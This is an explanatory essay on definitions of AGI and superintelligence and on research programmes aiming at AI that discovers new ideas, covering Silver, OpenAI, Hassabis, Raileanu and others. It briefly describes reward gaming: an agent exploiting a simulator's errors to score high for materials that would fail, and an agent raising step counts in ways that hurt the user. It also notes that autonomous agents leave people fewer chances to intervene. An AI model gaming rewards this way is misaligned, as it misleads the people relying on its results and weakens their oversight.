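# Whether AI Will Surpass Humans in Every Domain, and the Effort to Build Systems That Produce New Ideas

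## What it would mean to surpass humans, and what counts as a new idea

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and programs now exceed people at many other individual tasks. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the field began in the 1950s about whether it could exceed people at every task, and several companies now aim to build AI that does. Some researchers also want to build systems that discover things no person has known. Such a discovery can be called a net-new idea, meaning a result, method or concept that was not already in the human record, rather than a restatement or retrieval of something known.

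The goals of surpassing humans and producing new ideas overlap only partly. Most adults never discover a new theorem or drug, so a machine could equal most adults at most things without ever discovering one. A program that only searches for theorems might find new ones every week and be useless for anything else.

### Four definitions and a kitchen

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could replace a person in nearly any operation that needs one. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The term now usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, but authors disagree about which people and how many tasks. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal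 of AI research* (2025) includes a table of definitions, one of which uses the smartest humans as the standard for every cognitive skill. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by the authors, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prefer to define AGI as human-level or better performance at most economically valuable work, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. They concede that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

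The "Levels of AGI" scheme, proposed by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can do. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above all humans. The same grades apply to narrow systems, so AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a scheme of this kind locates systems in a space without setting a single threshold.

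Superintelligence is a higher standard. In his 2014 book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Two further terms come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The core of this definition has not changed since the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Full automation of labour applies the same test to occupations, and arrives when people could build machines to carry out any of them better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions,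 AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Sources define these labels differently. Sarma and colleagues use an older and much lower bar for HLMI, taken from a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which requires a machine to carry out most human professions at the level of a typical human. They also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, but the survey definition of that term rules out this requirement.

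Definitions of surpassing humans differ widely. Suppose a program proves theorems better than any living mathematician but cannot run a restaurant kitchen. Whether it counts as surpassing humans depends on the definition and on what else it can do.

| Imagined system | AGI | Superintelligence | HLMI and full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superb at proofs, nothing else | No | No | No |
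| Superb at proofs, as good as a skilled professional at all other desk work, no use in a kitchen | Yes | No | No |
| Far beyond the best experts at all desk work, no use in a kitchen | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Slightly better and cheaper than the workers at everything, kitchen included | Yes | No | Yes |

A machine that cannot cook could still count as AGI on most accounts, because most accounts concern cognitive work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), physical skills add to a system's generality in the DeepMind scheme but are not a condition of it. The same machine would not count as HLMI, which covers every task, including cooking. Nor would a machine that cooked better than any human but cost more than a cook's wages. The bottom row shows that HLMI does not imply superintelligence either, because a small margin over humans is enough for HLMI but not for superintelligence.

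HLMI and full automation of labour have the same verdict in every row. Grace and colleagues regard the two as nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Survey respondents evidently do not, because the latest round gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues do not know why such gaps appear, but one of their guesses is that people picture physical work, such as kitchen work, when they think of occupations and forget it when they think of tasks.

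### Better than whom?

Whether AI surpasses humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. The least demanding comparison is with ordinary people. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems and a demographically representative sample of adults, all with at least a secondary education, on the same tasks under the same conditions. They sort the tasks under ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and place the system on the human distribution for each. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on each faculty, and is probably a better all-rounder than any of them, since few people come near the top in everything.

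That is still far from beating specialists. In a sample of a thousand adults, ten people are in the top one percent for reasoning, and quite possibly none of them does mathematics for a living. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability.

A stricter comparison sets the machine against the best surgeon at surgery, the best number theorist at number theory, and likewise in every other field. No human could match all of these experts. Sarma and colleagues call a system that could, at least in cognitive work, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", a term from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Such a system matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

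Surpassing an institution is different from surpassing a person, and the usual definitions of AGI and HLMI do not mention institutions. A research institute owns instruments, divides its labour, catches its members' mistakes and keeps the knowledge people gained there forty years ago. A machine could beat each of its scientists at that scientist's own speciality and still produce less than the institute does. But software can run in many copies, and a thousand copies of a merely good researcher, if they coordinated well, might outproduce an institute full of better ones. Bostrom had this in mind when he wrote of collective superintelligence. Of the targets that Sarma and colleagues list, two come closest to comparing AI with an institution: systems that automate nearly all of AI research and development, and systems that carry scientific research from hypothesis to finished experiment. Each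 would replace an organisation's whole pipeline rather than a person.

### New to whom?

Novelty, like superiority, depends on the point of comparison. The standard vocabulary comes from *The Creative Mind* (1990) by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. A child who notices, without help, that adding up successive odd numbers always gives a square (1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has had a psychologically creative idea, although the pattern has been known for thousands of years. An idea is historically creative if nobody had it before, as with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. A net-new idea has to be historically new.

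Both kinds of newness are hard to establish for machines. A language model has learned from a large part of everything people have written, so an outsider often cannot tell whether it worked out a clever argument itself or learned it in training. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private for this reason. An idea that is new to humanity must be absent from the whole human record, and a search of that record can always miss an old paper in an obscure journal. A model that rederives a known theorem absent from its training data has produced something new to itself but not to humanity, while one that retrieves a forgotten result has produced nothing new in either sense, though the result may be useful.

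Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how an idea comes about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules and finds something that nobody had noticed, as when a chess player discovers a strong reply in an opening that people have studied for a century. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes previously impossible thoughts possible. The usual example is non-Euclidean geometry. Geometers had tried for two thousand years to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, until a few of them dropped it in the nineteenth century and found that a consistent geometry remained.

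An idea can be new to the system that produces it, new to humanity, or new in the sense of changing the framework. The third sense is not quite a further step beyond the second, because an idea can meet either standard without meeting the other. Nikolai Lobachevsky published his non-Euclidean geometry in 1829, and János Bolyai, working independently, published his in 1832. Bolyai's idea was as transformational as Lobachevsky's, though strictly it was no longer new to humanity. Conversely, most of what scientists publish is new to humanity but changes no framework. A claim that AI produces "new ideas" is therefore ambiguous until somebody says whether it means unprecedented results or new frameworks, since there can be strong evidence for one and little for the other.

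Newness alone is also easy to achieve, since a random string of letters is almost certainly new. Psychologists commonly require a creative product to be of high quality as well. Burnell and colleagues find quality hard to measure, because judgements of it are subjective and differ between fields, especially when the product has features nobody has seen before. They leave creativity out of their ten faculties and instead test components of it, such as the ability to generate many distinct ideas. People also dispute whether a machine's output can be *really* creative, but none of these definitions depends on the answer.

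### Open-endedness

A single new idea might be luck. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tried to define a system that keeps having them. Their definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artefacts (papers, proofs, aircraft designs, strategies for a game) and an observer who watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes later. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing only the first t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended, for that observer, if two conditions hold:

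Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition is that, if what the observer has seen is held fixed, there is always a later artefact that is harder to predict. The second is that any given artefact becomes easier to predict with each earlier one the observer sees. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows a research laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would not predict Maxwell's equations, and would be even less likely to predict quantum mechanics, but each body of work helps the student understand the next.

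Random noise, such as television static, fails the definition because it lacks novelty. An observer soon learns its statistics, and after that no future frame is harder to predict than any other, because the definition averages out pure chance. Hughes and colleagues make noise fail on learnability instead by adding a remote control that keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise. Every switch can surprise the viewer, but nothing in the earlier channels helps predict the next one. A solved game also fails on novelty, because no strategy that a Go program discovered could be new to an oracle that already knew perfect play.

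Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, because in training it kept finding strategies that beat them even after they had studied its earlier ones. AlphaGo could only play Go, so a system can be open-ended without being general. An open-ended system can also have weaknesses in its own field. Other researchers later found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat programs of the same family. Some systems are open-ended only for a time. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training, and Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended.

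One odd consequence is that a machine would stop being open-ended for people if they could no longer learn from its discoveries, however good those discoveries were. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and think superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as they can learn to understand it.

### Possible, reachable, and when

Disputes about machines surpassing people conflate three questions: whether it is possible, whether current methods lead to it, and when it would happen. A firm no to the first would settle the other two, but few other answers to one question would settle another.

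Hughes and colleagues, for example, think that people can build superhuman AI. But in 2024 they wrote that gains from scaling up models trained on passively collected data would soon level off short of it, and that systems would have to generate their own experience, for instance through reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever actions earn more reward). Their view implies no date, because someone who thinks present methods are inadequate can expect the missing invention next year or next century. A forecaster who names a year is also saying that superhuman AI is possible, but not how to build it, and may be counting on an invention that nobody has made yet.

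Researchers gave similarly mixed answers in a small poll from October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 3.9% thought AGI impossible, while 52.4% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% (20 people) thought present methods are sufficient. Yet 22.3% (23 people) thought AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. At least three respondents therefore thought AGI already exists but did not call present methods sufficient to build it.

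## What the researchers say they are building

Just over half of the researchers in that October poll thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Several prominent researchers have said which breakthrough they think is needed, and some have founded companies to pursue it. They want to build quite different systems. David Silver wants one that learns everything for itself without reading any human text. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, and some scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta want a tool or a partner for people.

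### A learner with no human data

David Silver ran reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, where he led the work on AlphaGo. He left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a new company in London. A person familiar with his thinking said he wants to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

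Huang and Lin give a fuller account in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written on behalf of Sequoia Capital, which co-led the company's first funding round. They describe a "superlearner" that learns everything, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience. It would not imitate anyone, and it would skip pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict vast amounts of human writing. If it worked, they write, it might derive the laws of physics from first principles or invent branches of mathematics that nobody has thought to ask about. A new branch of mathematics would be a net-new idea, unlike known laws of physics, which would be new only to the machine. Huang and Lin give no date for either and call the timeline uncertain.

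Silver wants to start from nothing because he thinks human text limits any system that learns from it. On a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, he said that large language models are powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and that AIs will have to "figure things out for themselves" to get past it. Kahn explains that language models first learn from what people have written, and then human raters score their answers, so a good idea that looks wrong to the raters gets a bad score.

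This is a fair description of a model trained only to imitate text and please raters, but it fits current language models less well. According to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, the leading companies now also train their models on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematical problems, and reward them for success. A verifier (a procedure that checks a result without human judgement) can approve a proof that every rater would have dismissed. If OpenAI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems hold up, they are also evidence against the claim that a model that began with human text cannot discover anything. Silver's narrower claim, that starting with human text is worse than starting without it, is still unresolved.

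*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round. The British government's investment arm, Sovereign AI (2026), took part, and its head of ventures described a system that "discovers new knowledge from its own experience, rather than ours". Another investor, Index Ventures, describes the goal in *The Superlearner* as intelligence beyond what any person, or all people collectively, could achieve. That is a harder standard than beating the best expert in each field. The company had no product as of June, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

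Much of what the public knows about Ineffable's aims therefore comes from part-owners who want the company to attract staff and more money. Their statements are good evidence of what Silver intends to try, but poor evidence that it will work. It is also hard to infer from the valuation how likely the investors think success is. If a company that built superintelligence would be worth $5 trillion, an investor who gave Ineffable one chance in a thousand would still value it at $5 billion today. Huang and Lin call the bet contrarian. Nobody has announced a dated milestone, so outsiders have no date on which they could conclude that the plan had failed.

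### Action, observation, reward, update

In April 2025, before leaving DeepMind, Silver made the technical case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay he wrote with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that human data by definition doesn't include new theorems or technologies. To go further, a system needs data that improves as it does, and they think it can produce such data by acting and observing the results.

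Every reinforcement learner repeats a cycle in which it observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. A Go program observes the board, places a stone and receives a reward if it wins the game. Silver and Sutton want to build systems that learn this way in the world at large.

One of the researchers' examples is an agent that looks for a stronger material. A chatbot can only send text to a person and read the reply. This agent could also run code, operate a robotic arm in a laboratory and read the instruments. It would work for months or years and carry what it learned from one experiment to the next, whereas a chatbot usually starts each conversation with little or no memory of the last. Some experiments would have no immediate benefit but would help the agent much later.

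The system's reward would be a measurement, such as the tensile strength of the sample. Silver and Sutton call such a reward grounded because it comes from the consequences of an action rather than an expert's prior opinion of it. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was delicious. A chef who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be bad is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton argue that only prejudgement limits the system to what experts already appreciate.

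A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so they sketch a way to combine many. A neural network takes in the user's request and signals from the environment, and gives out the reward. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Training then solves one problem inside another. Write w for the adjustable settings of the reward network, r for the rewards it gives out, π for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and u for how satisfied the user reports being:

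Inner problem: given w, find the policy π(w) that maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …].

Outer problem: choose w to maximise E[u(π(w))].

The inner problem can use huge amounts of automatic measurement, while the outer one needs only occasional feedback from a person. If the agent starts to raise step counts in ways that hurt the user's knees, the user complains and w changes. Silver and Sutton say this could correct many badly chosen goals over time, though they do not claim it guarantees good ones.

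In the last step, the update, the agent adjusts its policy. It may also maintain a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action. The agent can then try an experiment in the model before spending a week on the real one. When the real result differs from the prediction, the agent corrects the model.

The essay is less radical than Ineffable's plan. Silver and Sutton thought that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. One of their main examples, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, while the superlearner would start from none.

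### Move 37 and AlphaZero

Silver's case depends heavily on Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked so strange that expert commentators took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be key to winning the game. As Kahn points out, human raters scoring the program's moves might have given this one a low score, and training on their scores would have taught the program not to play it.

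AlphaGo had learned from human games before it played Move 37, so the move is not evidence that human data hold a system back. Better evidence came in 2017 from AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Huang and Lin credit the removal of human data with raising the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points below an opponent should score about one point in 1,800 games. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better design than the program that beat Lee. Silver's team's 2017 paper compared it with AlphaGo Master, which had nearly the same design but started from human games and used some hand-built features. Master reached about 4,850, and AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Learning from scratch therefore raised the rating by a few hundred points rather than 1,300.

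AlphaZero went on to learn chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone. Silver and Sutton write that it discovered fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go and changed how people play both. In Boden's terms, this was exploratory creativity, because people had fixed the rules and the program found new strategies within them.

### Where the loop breaks

Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules are enough to simulate the game perfectly, so a program can play millions of games for the cost of electricity, and the winner is always clear. Silver and Sutton concede that the learning systems of that period never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They expect richer actions and flexible rewards to make that possible.

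One obstacle is the time each trial takes. AlphaProof could generate about a hundred million further proofs in training because software checked each one. If each attempt had needed a day in a laboratory, the same number would have taken a thousand laboratories about 270 years. An agent that learns from physical experiments must therefore learn far more from each one than AlphaProof did from each proof. Silver and Sutton point out that new drugs need trials in patients however quickly a machine designs them, and they suggest that such delays may slow AI's self-improvement.

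A simulator would be cheaper, but people have to build it from what they already know. An agent that trains in a simulated materials laboratory can discover surprising consequences of the simulator's equations. It can also exploit the simulator's errors to earn high rewards for materials that would crumble in reality. Sutton, who has since co-founded a company called Oak Lab, now argues in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, and calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Huang and Lin say that Silver's superlearner will learn in "a world built to teach it". Silver and Sutton, who wrote the essay together, may now disagree about how much an agent can learn in a simulated world.

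Rewards are even harder. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent whose goal is to reduce global warming could use measured carbon dioxide as its reward. But carbon dioxide levels respond over years to what billions of people do, so the agent would have almost no way to tell which of its own actions had helped. For a new theory in physics, it is not even clear what to measure.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gives similar conditions for choosing problems in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He says a problem suits present techniques if it amounts to searching a vast number of combinations, if there are enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the structure of that search space, and if there is a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding met these conditions. An average protein could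 take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, biologists had worked out about 150,000 real structures over several decades, and DeepMind's AlphaFold learned enough from those to predict the rest. Hassabis thinks many problems meet the conditions, but it is not obvious that deciding which question to ask is one of them.

### What the reward should be for

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, thinks this missing reward is the main obstacle. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk she gave that year, describes her goal as a general system that makes groundbreaking discoveries in many fields faster than people can. She observes that current research agents, language models that propose an idea, run an experiment and try again, improve quickly at first and then stall, while human experts working on the same open problem keep improving.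 More computing time does not get the agents past this plateau. They are good at varying and combining known methods but weak at the conceptual leaps that change a field.

Her own team found the same thing with MLGym, a test environment it built for agents to run machine learning experiments. Simple agents could raise their scores by adjusting settings and swapping one known architecture for another, but they did not invent a method that a human expert would want to adopt.

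Raileanu's remedy includes the reinforcement learning that Silver favours, for cases where progress can be measured. She also wants agents to search without a fixed target, an idea she takes from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. She argues that an engineer in the 1800s could not have built a computer by improving the abacus, because early computers needed vacuum tubes, which other people later invented to amplify radio signals. An engineer who rewarded only progress towards a computer would have ignored the vacuum tube. She therefore proposes keeping a population of ideas, altering them at random and selecting survivors for novelty, diversity and interest as well as performance.

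The remaining ingredient is practice at discovery. An agent that works through very many research problems might get better at research in general, just as some DeepMind agents learned to adapt quickly to unfamiliar simulated worlds. Her team's DiscoBench can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks for agents to practice on. In early results, agents trained on more tasks, and more varied ones, did better on tasks they had never seen.

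No one has a good measure of how interesting an idea is, and Raileanu does not claim to have solved this problem. She told her audience that the key is whether you have "the right signal." Her stopgap is to ask a language model what a person would find interesting. That may be useful, but it partly brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton complain about, because the model learned from people what counts as interesting and might reject an idea for the same reasons they would.

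### The Eureka machine

In his talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* on 1 July 2026, Richard Socher (2026) described his long-term aim as a "Eureka machine" that invents humanity's future inventions. A swarm of agents would work with existing knowledge, measurements, simulations and physical laboratories in every field from physics to economics. Socher wants the system to become good at AI research first, then apply that skill to other sciences. His company, Recursive, has begun with problems where the feedback signal is easy to get. He speculated that AI might go from worse than people to better at any specific task over sixty years, or perhaps thirty, a slower schedule than his competitors'.

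He distinguishes automated research on another model from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system finds its own shortcomings and redesigns its training and machinery to fix them. The work Recursive has reported so far is of the first kind. Its system worked on three public benchmarks with existing scores to beat.

| Benchmark | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of a small language model after five minutes' training (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
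| Time to train a small language model to a set quality | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed of 235 programs for graphics chips (1.0 is the estimated limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

These gains are modest, but people, many of them with AI help, had already worked hard on the benchmarks. The training record had not yet been officially timed. The first result is the most interesting for the question of new ideas, because the system changed the small model's architecture rather than just adjusting its settings. It gave the model quick access to statistics about pairs and triples of neighbouring words or word fragments. But the technique resembles earlier ones, so it may have been new only to that model. It looks most like what Boden called combinational creativity, and Raileanu already grants that agents can do that.

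### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Unlike most of the others, OpenAI has set dated goals. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two deadlines in October 2025. The company wanted an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and a stronger one that could work as a researcher by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its first goal, a research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the tasks, and OpenAI says that its staff set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. A system could therefore meet the definition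 without producing a new idea of its own.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI's agents do a lot of work but still need supervision. They now do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, so this does not contradict it, but these tasks were also shorter than the few days it mentions. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI set the goal, chose the definition and did the measuring, and it calls its methods preliminary.

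The 2028 goal is vaguer. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), so that each improvement helps with the next. It has not said how good the researcher must be or how much supervision is allowed, so people could disagree in March 2028 about whether the goal had been met. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely and is not committed to rapid RSI. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

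Companies may want machines that make discoveries for several reasons. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told The Economist that the company cares about science. The Economist suspects that AI developers also pursue discovery because they are running out of hard tests for their models, and unsolved problems with checkable answers make excellent training material. Both motives could be real. The second would explain why so much of the effort goes into mathematics and code, where answers can be checked quickly, but it gives no reason to expect equal effort in fields where checking is slow.

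### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Hassabis describes a more limited role for AI than Silver does, at least at first. He told James Manyika, a Google executive, that for the next decade or so, scientists should think of AI as a tool. People would supply the conjectures and hypotheses, and the tools would make scientists perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. Later systems might become more like collaborators.

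He thinks asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that current systems cannot do it. They can solve hard problems, but he doubts they could come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers. AlphaGo found a great strategy in Go, but he would like to see a system invent a game as elegant.

One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew by 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Free Press Journal (2026), summarising a later profile in the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the cutoff as 1911. By 1910 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. In 1911 he added a paper on how gravity bends light,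 so a system trained on that paper too would have slightly less to work out.

A pass would be impressive because general relativity changed the framework of physics. The result would be new only to the system, which makes the test practical because the examiners already know what a correct answer looks like. Silver and Sutton write that a machine trained on human thought from a given period would tend to reason in that period's terms, such as spirits, gods or Newton's mechanics, and would need contact with reality to escape them. Einstein got most of the way by thinking about facts already in print. A machine that did the same from text alone would show that contact with reality through old books can sometimes be enough.

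Leaked knowledge could easily ruin the result. A library scan with the wrong date, or a modern preface to a Victorian textbook, might mention curved spacetime. So might the examples that developers use to teach a model to answer questions, if present-day people or models wrote them. Examiners could look for leaks by asking the system about the First World War, but a system that knew nothing about the war might still have been exposed to relativity. Examiners could also leak the answer themselves by asking, for example, whether gravity might be a kind of curvature. Or they might have the system generate a million theories and pick out the one they recognised, but then they would have done much of the discovering themselves. To pass fairly, the system would have to single out the theory using the evidence it had. It could do this partly by showing that the theory explains a small drift in Mercury's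 orbit, which astronomers had measured in the nineteenth century and Newton's theory could not account for.

Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1910 than current models train on, so a model might do poorly because it had too little training data. Very few physicists in 1910 could have passed the test, but Hassabis can still use it because he defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, including the rarest.

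He says that for now "the answer is clearly no", but he doesn't describe a trial. Today's leading models could not be given the test because their training data covers relativity, so someone would have to train a new model on texts that predate it. His answer seems to be a judgement about how inventive current systems are. It is also in tension with his latest forecast that AGI is only two to three years away. If AGI must be able to make leaps like Einstein's, the decade in which people supply all the hypotheses would have to end early.

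### Building a partner

Some researchers think that replacing human scientists is the wrong goal. Weston and Foerster, writing from Meta's research laboratory, argue this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025). They agree with Silver that AI will eventually surpass humans by a large margin on every measure of performance, but they disagree about how to get there. They want developers to aim for AI that does AI research together with people, and to improve both.

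Weston and Foerster expect research by people and machines together to be faster as well as safer. Each big advance in AI, such as the combination of a large set of labelled images and a new neural network that transformed image recognition, took people years of work and many dead ends. Machines cannot yet find the next one alone, but people and machines are good at different things, so a mixed team should find it sooner. People who take part at every step can also notice when the research is heading somewhere dangerous. Weston and Foerster contrast this with the era of experience, and quote Silver and Sutton's admission that autonomous agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene.

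Foerster and Weston want new benchmarks that measure how well an AI system helps people choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors, and they want models trained to score higher on them. They point to programming, where models improved a great deal once developers worked on it directly. Foerster earlier co-wrote *The AI Scientist* (2024), an attempt to automate research from the idea to the finished paper. He and Weston now say that the aim should be better research, not a faster supply of papers.

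Weston and Foerster's argument about speed is convincing for the present but weaker for the future they predict. If AI keeps overtaking people at one research skill after another, the human member of the team will eventually slow it down. They also accept that success would produce a superintelligence able to improve itself, and people would stay involved after that only if somebody insisted on it. Their argument about safety has a similar weakness, because people can steer only research they understand. They hope AI will teach its human partners enough to keep up. They report no experiment that compares human-AI teams with autonomous agents on either speed or safety.

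In 2026 a research assistant built to Weston and Foerster's design might look much like OpenAI's intern, since people direct both. If people later intervened less often, OpenAI would see a step towards the automated researcher, whereas Weston and Foerster would want to know whether people were intervening less because the work was good or because they could no longer follow it.

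## Why proponents call it a question of feasibility

Silver, Socher, Hassabis and OpenAI want to build different things, but they all describe success as something a system would do, such as inventing a branch of mathematics, beating a benchmark or finishing a few days' research. A system could do any of these whether or not it was really thinking. Their question is therefore one of feasibility, namely whether a machine can reach a stated level of performance, by what method and at what cost. This reading is mostly an inference from their goals, since they have mainly published plans, definitions and measurements. They have only occasionally made the argument, whose classic version is 76 years old, that the philosophical questions can wait.

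### Turing's replacement

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing raised the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it within a paragraph. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, one would have to find it by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. His new question was based on a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

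In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator types questions on almost any subject, from chess to poetry, without seeing or hearing who answers. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions. Like most definitions of AGI, his game covers desk work but not physical work such as cooking.

Turing then specified that he was asking whether any imaginable digital computer would do well, rather than whether the computers of 1950 would. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, if it has the right program. Turing could therefore consider a single computer and ask whether a suitable program exists, which is purely a question about possibility.

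Turing saw that the imitation game could be unfair. A machine might do something that should be called thinking but is unlike what people do, and lose for that reason. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it would not matter if a machine could play well anyway. The objection is stronger when the aim is to surpass people. As Turing pointed out, a machine that was perfect at arithmetic would have to make deliberate mistakes to avoid being identified. Like Turing, AI companies replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of performance, but they choose tests, such as proving an open conjecture, that reward a machine for doing what people cannot.

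Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, said that Turing intended the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda", a remark that Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to it. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and said that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

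### Lovelace's objection

One of the objections he discussed bears directly on new ideas. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

In one of his replies, Turing followed the physicist Douglas Hartree in saying that Lovelace was describing the evidence she had rather than a limit on all machines. The Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed. This is correct, but it does not show that any machine can originate anything.

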